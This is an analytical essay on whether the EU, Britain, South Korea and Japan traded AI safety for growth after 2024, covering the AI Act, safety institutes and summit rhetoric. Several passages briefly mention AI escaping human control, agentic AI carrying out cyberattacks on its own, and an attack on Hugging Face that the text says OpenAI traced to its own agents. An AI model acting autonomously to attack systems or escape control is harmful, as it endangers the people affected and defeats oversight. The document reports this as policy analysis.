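# Rhetoric and substance in the turn from AI safety to growth: the EU, Britain, South Korea and Japan since 2024

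## The claimed turn from safety to growth, and how to test it

By the end of 2024 the European Union, Britain, South Korea and Japan had all started to govern artificial intelligence as a possible danger as well as a source of income. The EU had a law, South Korea had just passed one, Britain had promised one, and Japan had issued guidelines for companies. All four also had public bodies to study or supervise frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. From early 2025 their leaders spoke less about danger and more about growth, investment and simpler rules. Many commentators concluded that US allies had given up AI safety for growth.

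In *European AI FOMO* ("fear of missing out"), published by Verfassungsblog in 2026, the legal scholars Felix Bieker and Katherine Nolan argue that the European Commission, the EU's executive, became so anxious about losing AI-driven growth that fundamental rights became an afterthought, "rhetorically and substantively". They point to a directive on AI liability that the Commission withdrew in 2025, and to a package of amendments to digital law that it proposed that November. Others use stronger words for the part of the package that amended the EU's AI Act. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch calls it a rollback in *The AI Omnibus*. The Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM) places it in a "broader deregulatory turn" in *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation*, and the trade publication The Next Web ran the headline *Europe is dismantling its own rulebook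 to compete with America*.

These critics worry mostly about data protection and about AI in areas such as health care or hiring. The analyst Anton Leicht addresses frontier AI more directly. He argues that the AI Act has faltered through repeated delays and that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) sets out to examine his argument.

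The claim concerns both actions and rhetoric, and a quotation from a speech can only support the part about rhetoric. A proposal is also weak evidence, because it can change before adoption. Bieker and Nolan wrote about a Commission draft in January 2026, but the final text of 29 June kept a registration duty that the Commission had wanted to remove, according to the law firm Cooley. The test therefore has to compare adopted law, actual spending and work with what existed before the tone changed.

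### Where each government stood on 31 December 2024

The baseline is whatever was law, funded or formally promised on the last day of 2024.

The EU's AI Act had entered into force on 1 August 2024, but none of its duties on companies applied yet. The Act set a date for each group of duties, from February 2025 to August 2027, so the timetable is part of the baseline. The proposed liability directive was still pending, so its withdrawal left existing law unchanged.

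Britain had no AI statute. The Labour Party had promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Its new government repeated the aim in the King's Speech of July 2024, but in looser terms and without a date. In February 2025, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* surveyed several countries and described the British approach as non-statutory so far, with draft legislation possible within months.

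South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, five days before the baseline date, and the Act was due to apply from January 2026. Japan relied on voluntary guidelines for businesses that develop, supply or use AI.

At the outset, only the EU and South Korea had enacted binding AI duties that could be weakened. Japan had none, so its legal requirements could only stay the same or increase, and Britain had only a promise, which it could keep or break. Growth was also already an aim in the texts. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) describes the South Korean approach as development policy combined with a comprehensive statute, and Bieker and Nolan themselves note that Article 1 of the AI Act names a better internal market among its aims. A passage about competitiveness in a 2025 document is therefore not, by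 itself, evidence of a turn.

The safety institutes are newer than the drafts of the AI Act. In November 2023 the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where governments signed a declaration on the risks of frontier systems. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute the same month, and the United States followed. *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft plan by Japan's Cabinet Office for strengthening the Japanese institute, traces that institute to the same summit. Prime Minister Kishida ordered its creation in December 2023, and the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) opened in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body. South Korea opened an institute in November 2024. The nearest counterpart in the EU is the AI Office, a unit of the Commission that, unlike the others, is a regulator. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every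 evaluation body in the twenty jurisdictions they studied lacks the power to act on its findings.

### How the AI Act sorts AI

Two of the cases depend on different parts of the AI Act, and much confusion about a European retreat comes from treating the Act as a single set of rules. The Act distinguishes between a model, which is the trained program, and a system, which is a product built around a model or simpler software. Most of the Act governs systems according to their use. A separate chapter governs general-purpose models, whatever their later use.

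| Part of the Act | What it covers | Main duties | Original start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | Uses that the Act bans outright, such as social scoring | Nobody may market or use them | 2 February 2025 |
| High-risk systems, Annex III | Stand-alone systems in sensitive areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing | Risk management, data governance, documentation, human oversight, monitoring after sale | 2 August 2026 |
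| High-risk systems, Annex I | AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys | As for Annex III | 2 August 2027 |
| Transparency duties (Article 50) | Chatbots, deepfakes and other generated content | Tell people that they face a machine; label the content | 2 August 2026 |
| General-purpose models | Models that perform many different tasks and fit into many products | Documentation, information for firms that build on the model, respect for copyright | 2 August 2025 |
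| Models with systemic risk | The most capable general-purpose models | All of the general-purpose duties, plus evaluation, risk reduction and reports of serious incidents | 2 August 2025 |

Several rows can apply to one product. Suppose a software firm sells a chatbot that interviews and ranks job applicants, and the chatbot runs on another company's large model. The model's developer must meet the general-purpose duties. The software firm must meet the high-risk duties, because hiring is on the Annex III list, and must also tell applicants that they are talking to a machine.

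The Act places its heaviest duties on developers of models classed as posing systemic risk. The legal criterion is "high-impact capabilities", which regulators are to judge with technical tools such as benchmarks. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP meets this criterion, though the number does not replace it. One FLOP is a single floating-point calculation, and the total used in training is a rough gauge of a model's scale.

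The two halves of the Act also rely on different supporting documents. The high-risk duties depend on technical standards that spell out, for instance, what adequate risk management is, and those standards were late. For general-purpose models, the Commission arranged a voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can use to show that they comply. A delay in one half is therefore not evidence of a change in the other.

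### Four measures and their traps

**Legal duties.** For each duty in the baseline, the government kept it, delayed it, dropped it, strengthened it or, where the baseline held only a promise, never proposed it. Each duty must be assessed separately because one law can relax some duties and tighten or add others. The AI Omnibus, the regulation that amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties but also banned systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent.

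Delay is the contested outcome. AlgorithmWatch objects that some of the most important safeguards had not yet begun to apply when the Commission reopened the law, while the Commission called its proposal "targeted simplification". Both descriptions can be accurate. Postponing a duty leaves people without its protection until it takes effect, which is too late for someone whom hiring software wrongly rejects in the meantime. But the duty remains law, with a set start date, and companies that ignore it after that date break the law. Delay therefore counts here as a loss of protection for a known period, and would be more serious if legislators moved the date again.

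**Sanctions and their use.** This covers the fines a law provides, the body that can investigate, and whether that body has ever done so. A duty can be in force without being enforced. The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose AI models applied from 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. The Act included that one-year gap from the start, so the gap belongs to the baseline and isn't a concession to the turn towards growth.

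**Money and staff.** The figures that allow a comparison are yearly budgets in real terms, which means after inflation, and full-time posts. Official sources seldom give either in a clean form, and three mistakes are easy to make:

- Setting an announced sum against a yearly budget. The Cabinet Office of Japan lists £100 million as the British institute's initial budget, while the AI Security Institute, as that body has called itself since February 2025, reports £66 million per financial year. The pair looks like a cut of a third, but the larger figure has no year attached to it.
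- Treating one-off money as permanent. J-AISI's ¥8.8 billion came from a supplementary budget for fiscal 2025, and the governing party was still asking for a stable yearly grant that December.
- Counting heads that belong partly elsewhere. J-AISI's 31 people include staff who also hold posts at its parent agency or at RIKEN, a research institute.

**Evaluation work and access to models.** An institute may have money and staff but still not test any models. Japan's Cabinet Office conceded in April 2026 that J-AISI had lacked the resources to evaluate models itself and had written guides for companies instead. The relevant evidence is whether an institute has tested models, whether it did so before their public release (pre-deployment evaluation), and on what terms developers gave it access. Schwab and colleagues found no jurisdiction in their sample outside the EU that requires model developers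 to undergo evaluation. The British institute reports that it has access to leading models before release, but that access depends on the companies' consent. It could shrink without any change in the law, so a study of statutes would miss it.

The last trap, which affects all four measures, is to confuse AI regulation with the safety of frontier models. The two overlap only in part. Delaying rules on hiring software means less AI regulation in 2026, but it doesn't affect whether anyone checks a new model for its ability to help build a biological weapon. Britain has no AI statute, yet it has one of the largest public teams for testing frontier models. A critic who cares about discrimination in hiring and one who cares about catastrophic misuse can therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same year and both be correct. For the same reason, the four measures cannot be added into a single score,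 as no amount of funding for an institute makes up for the loss of a right to human oversight in a credit decision.

### What dismantling would look like

Political scientists call the withdrawal of policy "dismantling", which Gravey and Jordan's *Policy dismantling at EU level* defines as "the cutting, diminution or removal of existing policy". The paper uses a typology that Michael Bauer and Christoph Knill developed for national governments from the research behind *Dismantling Public Policy* (2012). It distinguishes four types of dismantling by whether politicians actively decided to dismantle and whether they want the public to notice.

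In *dismantling by default*, politicians leave a policy unchanged while conditions change, so the policy gradually provides less protection. This needs no decision and attracts little notice. A testing institute whose budget stays flat while the number of models grows would be an example. So would a compute threshold that nobody revises after developers learn to reach the same capabilities with less computation.

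In *dismantling by arena shifting*, policymakers deliberately but quietly move a policy to another level of government or another body, perhaps with a different budget. The AI Omnibus may be an example, since it took AI in machinery out of the direct reach of most high-risk rules and left it to the EU's machinery law. Whether this reduces protection depends on the health and safety requirements for AI that the Commission has to write into the machinery rules, so it can't be judged until they are written.

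In *symbolic dismantling*, politicians announce cuts but do not make them. For AI, this would mean a year of speeches against red tape that left every duty unchanged. If the turn to growth was only rhetorical, the record should show this type of dismantling.

*Active dismantling* is deliberate, and politicians publicize it because they want the credit. Repealing the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models would qualify, as would closing a safety institute, if a government presented it as a victory for growth.

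In practice, symbolic and active attempts differ by degree, and an active attempt that fails can look symbolic afterwards. Gravey and Jordan therefore place the two at opposite ends of a scale and count the deliberate steps politicians took. A minister who asks for a report on burdensome rules is near the symbolic end, while a Commission work programme that names the instrument to be cut is near the active end.

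The scheme fits AI policy imperfectly. It presupposes an existing policy, whereas the British bill was only promised. A lapsed promise resembles dismantling by default, except that there was no policy to erode. The scheme also has no category for a delay with a fixed end, which is deliberate and visible but leaves the duty in place. And it covers only reductions, so it cannot describe a government that added duties after 2024. Once the four measures have established a loss, the types are useful for describing how it happened.

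Their main value may be the track record that comes with them. Gravey and Jordan followed EU environmental policy from 1992 to 2016, when demands for cuts were frequent. In 1992 the British government circulated a list of 37 directives and regulations for dismantling, and in 2001 the Commission set out to cut the number of existing policies by 25 per cent by 2005, but missed the target. When a later Commission reviewed two nature protection directives, more than 500,000 people responded on the side of the environmental groups, and the Commission declared the directives fit for purpose. Attempts at dismantling became more active, but it did not happen on a large scale, and some of the targeted policies became stricter.

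The Commission did, however, propose far fewer new measures. Its work programme for 2015 contained 23, against a previous average of about 150 a year. This precedent suggests that loud talk of cuts is poor evidence that existing rules will be repealed, and that the more likely effect is fewer proposals for new ones. It should shift expectations only modestly, because environmental law, unlike the AI Act, had decades of organised support.

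### Earlier attempts to measure AI policy

In *Does the European Union have a reverse gear?*, Gravey and Jordan (2016) made this kind of before-and-after measurement for EU policy. They coded the direction in which policies changed between 1992 and 2014 and found that many of the policies politicians had targeted stayed the same, while some expanded. Work on AI has so far mostly looked at single points in time.

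The most detailed study is a working paper by Schwab and colleagues, which covers twenty jurisdictions, including all four discussed here. They read primary legal texts up to 30 July 2026 and recorded each provision on general-purpose AI in four areas: assessment of systemic risk, evaluation, prohibitions, and reports of serious incidents. When a full search found no provision, they recorded the absence as a finding. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three areas, but only 22 per cent of all provisions were in binding law. That low share may surprise readers who think governments have regulated frontier AI heavily. It cannot show a turn in either direction, because nobody has the matching percentage for 2024. The study also excludes voluntary industry commitments, so its counts may largely miss some of the arrangements under which companies hand over models for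 testing.

Prabhakar and colleagues score whole portfolios of official documents for seven countries and the EU, separating legal force from readiness to implement. They say the scores describe what a government provides on paper and do not estimate enforcement or results. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), written mainly at Chinese institutions, assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators. Most countries did better on institutions than on evaluation, verification and accountability, and fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The report warns against reading the results as a ranking.

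*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) presents a tool that scores policy texts on ten attributes, including safety and industrial policy. Comparing scores for documents from 2024 and 2026 could show whether the language had changed. However, the tool's corpus is mostly American, and text scores would not show whether a government had spent its budget or used its power to fine.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* has the most useful date, since its table shows which measures several governments had in place in February 2025, weeks after the baseline. But its categories are broad, such as whether a country has a governance institute or a labelling rule, and they do not match the provisions that Schwab and colleagues counted eighteen months later. Subtracting one study's figures from the other's would therefore be meaningless, and the comparison has to be made separately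 for each duty and budget.

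## What governments said in 2025 and 2026

From January 2025, the leaders of Britain and the EU put growth first when they spoke about AI, while South Korea and Japan presented it as a way to strengthen their economies. Most of them also restated a commitment to safety, usually in the same speech or plan. Some of the best-known growth slogans had already appeared in 2024.

### Britain as "AI maker"

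On 13 January 2025 the British government published Matt Clifford's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). Clifford, a technology investor who had helped organise the Bletchley summit, wrote it as an independent adviser. He wanted Britain to be "an AI maker, not an AI taker", with companies of its own at the frontier. He recommended that the government expand its public computing capacity for AI research at least twentyfold by 2030 and set up growth zones where data centres would get planning approval and clean power faster.

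Clifford advised ministers to preserve Britain's "pro-innovation approach" to regulation. He recommended that every regulator publish a yearly account of how it had enabled growth through AI. If that did not change regulators' behaviour, he said, the government should consider a central body with a "higher risk tolerance", which could license trial products despite a sector's rules and accept liability for the risks.

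The same chapter contains the plan's main passage on frontier safety. In recommendation 23, Clifford told the government to "continue to support and grow" the AI Safety Institute and to say quickly how it would regulate frontier models. He added that any such regulation should preserve the trust and collaboration the institute had built. He also wrote that the risks of underinvesting and underpreparing seemed much greater than "the risks from the opposite", but he was comparing spending too little on AI with spending too much, not judging how dangerous the models are.

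Prime Minister Keir Starmer launched the plan the same day in *PM speech on AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). He said his government would be "pro-growth and pro-innovation" on regulation and would "test and understand AI before we regulate it". He complained that fear of a small risk too often made public services miss a massive opportunity. He also praised the previous government for founding the safety institute and promised to build on it. However, he disagreed with his predecessors, arguing that "we shouldn't just focus on safety and leave the rest to the market".

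In the speech that set Britain's new tone, Starmer committed his government to all of Clifford's recommendations, including number 23. He thus renewed two safety commitments that anyone can check, a larger institute and early clarity on rules for frontier models. The second is hard to reconcile with his promise to test before regulating, because that promise has no deadline.

### The Paris summit

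The AI Action Summit of 10 and 11 February 2025 was the third in the series that began at Bletchley. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025), from a research group at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, contrasts it with Bletchley and describes a "significant change" towards competition and economic growth. The contrast is less sharp if the second summit is included. In Seoul in May 2024, seven months before the baseline date, governments signed a declaration on "safe, innovative and inclusive AI", which already put innovation beside safety.

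President Emmanuel Macron, the host, spoke to investors on the first evening. The official transcript, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), records him announcing €109 billion of investment in France and offering data centres the country's nuclear electricity with the words "plug, baby, plug". He promised that "we will simplify" and said Europe had to "synchronize with the rest of the world".

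In the transcript, Macron used that last phrase to talk about speed, although out of context it sounds like a plan to bring European AI law into line with American policy. He listed authorisations and clinical trials among the things to synchronise, said that the "key issue is about timing", and did not name the AI Act. He wanted data centres and the approval of AI products to follow the model of Notre-Dame cathedral's rebuilding, which had a fixed timetable, shorter procedures and one person in charge. He spoke briefly about protection, saying that France would go on defending copyright and protecting children and that the leaders would discuss "smart regulation" the next day.

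The next day, US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Macron replied, "We need these rules for AI to move forward," according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The Oman Observer's *AI development 'needs rules', says Macron* reported that he also called for further work on international governance. His speeches on the two days are compatible, since a government can want both rules and faster permits, but quoting only one of them misrepresents what he said at the summit.

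In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025), Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, called the Paris meeting "the third Summit on AI safety", although its organisers had dropped "safety" from the title. She said earlier summits had laid the groundwork for safety and this one was about action. Most of the rest of the speech was about computing power and money. She announced €50 billion of EU support on top of €150 billion that investors and industry had pledged. The programme included a new €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training AI models, according to the Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025).

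Von der Leyen then defended the AI Act, saying that AI "has to be safe" and that the Act's purpose was to give 450 million people one set of safety rules instead of 27 national ones. She immediately added, "we have to cut red tape. And we will." She did not say which red tape, so she could have meant shortening a form or removing a legal duty.

The subject of leaders' speeches and the order of their priorities changed, but simple word counts do not show either change. In Starmer's January speech, "safe" or "safety" occurs six times and "growth" four times, though his subject was plainly growth. Von der Leyen used "safe" or "safety" seven times in Paris, once in the phrase "safe space", and never said "growth". Macron used neither "safe" nor "safety" in his address to investors, but defended regulation the next day. The studies by Schwab, Prabhakar and their colleagues do not include such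 counts.

### Who did not sign in Paris

About sixty countries, including France, China and India, signed the summit's declaration. They pledged to make AI accessible to more people and sustainable for people and the planet, and to develop it in a way that was "transparent", "safe" and "secure and trustworthy". The United States and Britain declined to sign.

Many saw Britain's refusal as a break with its past, since it had hosted the first summit. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact told the BBC that the government risked "undercutting its hard-won credibility" on safe AI. UKAI, a trade body, cautiously welcomed the decision, hoping that the government would now look for more pragmatic solutions and keep close ties with American partners.

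The government said the text was too weak. According to a spokesperson, it agreed with much of the declaration but thought the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, found it difficult to tell what in the text the government disagreed with. His doubt is reasonable, because the government complained about omissions and ministers did not publish the wording they would have accepted.

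The declaration created no legal duties, so signing cost little, and Britain could decline without changing any rule at home.

Five months later, in July 2025, the minister Baroness Twycross (2025) repeated the explanation in a letter to a member of the House of Lords. She also wrote that the government was "clear in our ambition to bring forward AI legislation", which would allow the country to benefit from AI safely. She said the proposals would "minimise burden on businesses" and help make Britain a leader in "AI security", the term the government had adopted for its renamed institute. The letter gave no date for the promised law and did not say which companies it would cover.

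### Simplification in the EU

The EU's growth language began in September 2024, when Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and European Central Bank president, published a report on European competitiveness that the Commission had requested. Draghi counted about 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators, according to Lawfare, and argued that they hindered innovation by imposing precautions against future risks.

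According to heise online's *Draghi competition report*, Draghi found the ambitions behind the AI Act and the EU's data protection law praiseworthy in principle, but warned that the laws' complexity and overlaps could hold back European AI companies. He thought the EU had to balance stronger protection of fundamental rights and product safety against lighter requirements that would encourage investment.

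On 29 January 2025, at the start of its new term, the Commission adopted the Competitiveness Compass, a plan for its work over the following years. In a statement, it described the Compass as "basically the translation of the Draghi report" (IEU Monitoring, 2025). The plan's three pillars were innovation, decarbonisation and economic security. Simplification was one of the tools meant to serve all three, so the programme reached far beyond AI. The European Commission's *Digital initiatives under the Competitiveness Compass* (2025) called the Compass the first major initiative of the mandate.

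The demands became more specific over the year. On 16 September 2025 Draghi spoke at the Commission's conference on the first anniversary of his report. He said that Europe was in "an even more difficult situation", according to Agence Europe's *Mario Draghi reiterates his call for acceleration of investment and simplification*. He also called for a pause in the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, as PYMNTS's *Draghi Calls for Pause on Implementing EU's AI Act* (2025) reported, but he held no office and could not commit any government or EU institution to it. National leaders used similar language two months later. According to Science|Business, Chancellor Friedrich Merz demanded "radical simplification" of European regulation at a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin on 18 November, and Macron named simplification among his three priorities for Europe the following week.

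By then, speakers were using "simplification" for at least three different requests: removing overlaps between laws, pausing a law, and cutting duties. Legislators can remove overlaps, which Draghi's report had criticized, without lowering protection. A pause delays a law's effect but leaves its text as complicated as before. Cutting a duty makes the law both simpler and weaker. The speeches therefore don't show which of these the EU would choose.

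### National ambitions in South Korea and Japan

South Korea's slogan was to become one of the world's top three AI powers, which in practice meant third, behind the United States and China. President Yoon Suk Yeol set that goal in September 2024, when he opened a national committee on AI. Lee Jae-myung, who won the presidency for the rival party in June 2025, kept the goal and campaigned on 100 trillion won of AI investment. The slogan therefore predates both the baseline and the AI Basic Act, whose full title names two aims, developing AI and creating a basis for trust.

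Japan's promise to become "the most AI-friendly country in the world" also predates the supposed turn. The governing Liberal Democratic Party used the phrase in a white paper in April 2024, and it later became government policy. The cabinet adopted a first national AI plan on 23 December 2025 and a second in July 2026. According to the Government of Japan's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), the first plan presented AI as a response to population decline, weak domestic investment and stagnant wages. Its theme was "Japan Rebooted" through "Trustworthy AI".

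The second plan continues that pairing. In it, the cabinet repeated the AI-friendly slogan and attached the condition "while ensuring safety and security". The first of the plan's four principles is "promoting innovation while mitigating risks". Governance is one of its four areas of work, alongside using AI, building it and adapting society to it.

But "trustworthy" is broader than "safe". In the plan, it also covers respect for people's rights and Japan's freedom to choose its AI systems without depending too heavily on one country or company. A Japanese minister who promises trustworthy AI may be thinking of a chatbot that handles copyright properly, or of a domestic supplier, rather than of dangerous capabilities in frontier models.

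The cabinet also described trustworthiness as "Japan's competitive edge". Clifford had similarly argued that good regulation can speed up adoption, and von der Leyen had told the Paris audience that "safety is in the interest of business". This argument gives growth-minded governments a reason to keep safety measures that customers value, but much less reason to keep those that cost developers money and mainly protect people who never buy the product.

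### From New Delhi to the summer of 2026

India, which had co-chaired the Paris summit with France, hosted the next one, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. In a little over two years, the word in the summits' title had changed from "safety" to "action" to "impact". "Safe and Trusted AI" was one of the New Delhi summit's seven themes, but most of the others concerned access to AI and its use for development. The United States, which had refused to sign in Paris, endorsed the New Delhi declaration, as did China. The declaration was voluntary, like the Paris text.

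By July, Japan's government was writing more concretely about the dangers of AI. In the second plan, it called the technology's technical, social and national security risks "increasingly complex and serious". It was most concerned about agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out a series of steps on their own. The cabinet warned that such systems might find weaknesses in software, build an attack, carry it out and revise it without human help. It also warned of effects on employment and of uncertainty about who is responsible when an agent causes harm.

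In response, it said organisations should reduce their exposure under the direction of senior management and use advanced frontier models to find and repair weaknesses sooner. In the Government of Japan's *Summary of the Japan's Second AI Basic Plan* (2026), ministers also promised to review the country's AI law "proactively and continuously", to strengthen J-AISI and to host an AI summit in Japan.

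The cabinet adopted the plan on 14 July 2026. On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed an attack on its systems. OpenAI later traced the attack to its own AI agents. The plan's warnings about autonomous attacks were therefore not a response to that incident.

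## EU rules for general-purpose AI models: applied on schedule

The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models bears more directly on frontier AI than any other European rules that existed at the end of 2024. Its duties were due to start in August 2025, in the middle of the campaign for simpler rules, so they were an early test of what "simplification" would mean. They started on time. The Commission's powers to investigate and fine also took effect on schedule, on 2 August 2026, and by the end of that month it was using them to demand information from developers.

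### What every developer must do

Article 53 applies to every "provider" of a general-purpose model. A provider is a company, based inside or outside the EU, that develops such a model or has another firm develop it, and offers it in the EU under its own name. Under a rule of thumb in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. That threshold is a hundredth of the computation at which the Act presumes systemic risk. It is typical of models with about a billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), so Article 53 applies well beyond the handful of frontier developers.

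The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 53*, contains four main duties:

- The provider keeps a technical file on how it trained and tested the model and gives it to the AI Office on request. The file also covers the model's architecture, computing power and energy use.
- It gives firms that build products on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, and to meet their own duties under the Act.
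- It adopts a policy for complying with EU copyright law. In particular, it must detect and respect notices by which rights holders reserve their works from automated copying.
- It publishes a summary of the content it used for training, following a template from the AI Office.

Developers who release a model openly, under a free licence and with its parameters public, don't have to provide the technical file or the information for other firms, unless the model poses systemic risk. They still need a copyright policy and a training summary. A firm that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original, and then it has to document only its own changes.

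Outsiders can check the training summary more easily than anything else on this list, because anyone can see if it is missing. A company could neglect its technical file for a year without anyone noticing.

### Extra duties for models with systemic risk

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model's training compute crossing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will, if that comes first. This threshold is a tenth of the one South Korea later chose. The provider can argue that the model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced ones despite the compute used. The extra duties apply from the day the model crosses the threshold and end only when the Commission accepts this argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold for these duties, on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts.

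Article 55 then adds duties in four areas, according to the European Commission.

Providers must evaluate the model with standardised methods and state-of-the-art tools. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously, for instance by asking it to break into a mock computer network.

They must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level from developing, releasing or using the model. The European Commission's press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists examples including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, hacking, the manipulation of people, AI that escapes human control and harm to fundamental rights.

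The provider must document any serious incident and report it to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. Finally, it must protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and misuse, since a thief can run a stolen model without the developer's safeguards.

Article 55 names these tasks but does not set a level of risk at which a developer must withhold a model. A company could claim to have evaluated its model whether it tested thoroughly or superficially. The strictness of the duties therefore depends heavily on the documents that explain them, which were running late in early 2025.

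### How the date of August 2025 survived

The voluntary Code of Practice was not finished by the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025. At the start of July, a month before the duties were due to apply, companies still lacked the final Code, the Commission's guidelines on which models the duties covered, and the template for training summaries.

On 3 July more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French model developer Mistral AI, asked the Commission in an open letter for a two-year "clock-stop" on the rules for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. They argued that unclear and overlapping regulation was damaging European competitiveness. Their complaint about timing was fair, but the missing documents could justify a delay of some months at most, and the companies also wanted the time to be used to simplify the rules further.

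Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, answered the next day that there would be no pause and no grace period. Andreas Mätzler and Katharina Jokic, who advise model providers, write in *General-purpose AI models* that the Commission made this decision "despite industry pressure and its previous signals". They note that the missing guidelines had led to speculation about a delay. The Commission published the Code on 10 July and the guidelines and template later that month. The duties applied from 2 August.

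Regnier's answer held for only half of the companies' request, because in November the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules. Anton Leicht's charge that the Act has faltered through repeated delays applies to those rules but not to the chapter on general-purpose models, whose dates never changed. The AI Omnibus did not change the chapter's substance either. The Commission's online edition of the Act marks the passages that the Omnibus changed, and it has no marks in Article 53 or in Article 101, which sets the fines.

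The European Commission's one concession was a promise that, for the first year, the AI Office would treat companies that had signed the Code as acting in good faith even if they did not yet meet all of its commitments. The Commission gave up little by this, because the Act did not allow it to fine anyone that year.

### The Code of Practice and its critics

Independent experts wrote the Code after consulting companies, researchers, campaigners and public authorities. As Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains, the Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety chapter is meant only for developers of models with systemic risk. Companies that do not sign have to show the Commission by other means that they meet the same duties.

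The safety chapter sets specific numbers and procedures where the Act uses general terms. Signatories write down in advance which levels of risk they will accept and how they will measure them. They send the AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it. Where the Act requires incidents to be reported "without undue delay", the chapter sets deadlines for the first report: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten for a death.

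*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories of the whole Code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and objected to those on copyright and transparency. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Both companies remain bound by Articles 53 and 55, but the AI Office would have to judge Meta's safety work without an agreed standard. xAI's choice is less worrying for frontier safety, because the chapter it signed covers catastrophic risk.

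Critics on the other side complained that the drafters had given in to the companies. The draft of December 2024 required every signatory to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, but the next draft, in March 2025, made this optional. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act, including Brando Benifei and Axel Voss, protested to the Commission that volunteer experts were narrowing a text that legislators had agreed. In April, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl added that model developers had been given their own workshops with the drafters, while most of the roughly thousand other participants had far less access.

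Supporters of the shorter list rely on the Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers only risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. This includes help with building a biological weapon, for which weaker models are of little use, but arguably not discrimination against job applicants, which can result from using a small, old model as easily as a frontier model. The critics can reply that the same definition names negative effects on fundamental rights. As a compromise, the final Code requires signatories always to assess four risks (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation) and to look for others, including risks to fundamental rights.

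The critics are right that protection against discrimination weakened between the drafts. It is less clear whether this counts as a loss against the baseline, since the December 2024 draft was neither law nor a promise, and the four risks that matter most for frontier safety were all kept. The companies' influence is also hard to judge from the result, because the same process produced a safety chapter that Meta rejected as excessive.

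### Powers to investigate, restrict and fine

Until August 2026 the AI Office could not compel developers, but it held what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which companies explained how they assessed and reduced risk. Mätzler, who runs a firm that represents model providers, recalls the approach of that year as "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

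Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had a graduated set of powers, which *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains. Under Article 91 the AI Office can demand documents and information. If these are insufficient, or if the Scientific Panel warns of systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model. It can appoint independent experts for this and require access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 93 it can order a provider to comply, to reduce a risk, or, as a last resort, to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider can avoid such an order by offering commitments, which the Commission may make legally binding.

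The European Commission can back all of these powers with fines. Its *Article 101* sets the limit at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The legal text applies this limit to every kind of infringement, although Christoph gives a lower one of 1 per cent for companies that withhold information or access. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, share its preliminary findings and hear the company. It takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

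Sorainen's *European legal update* (2026) reports that on 20 July 2026, less than two weeks before the powers began, the Commission adopted the procedural rules for using them, including how it would get access to a model to evaluate it.

### The timetable for two models

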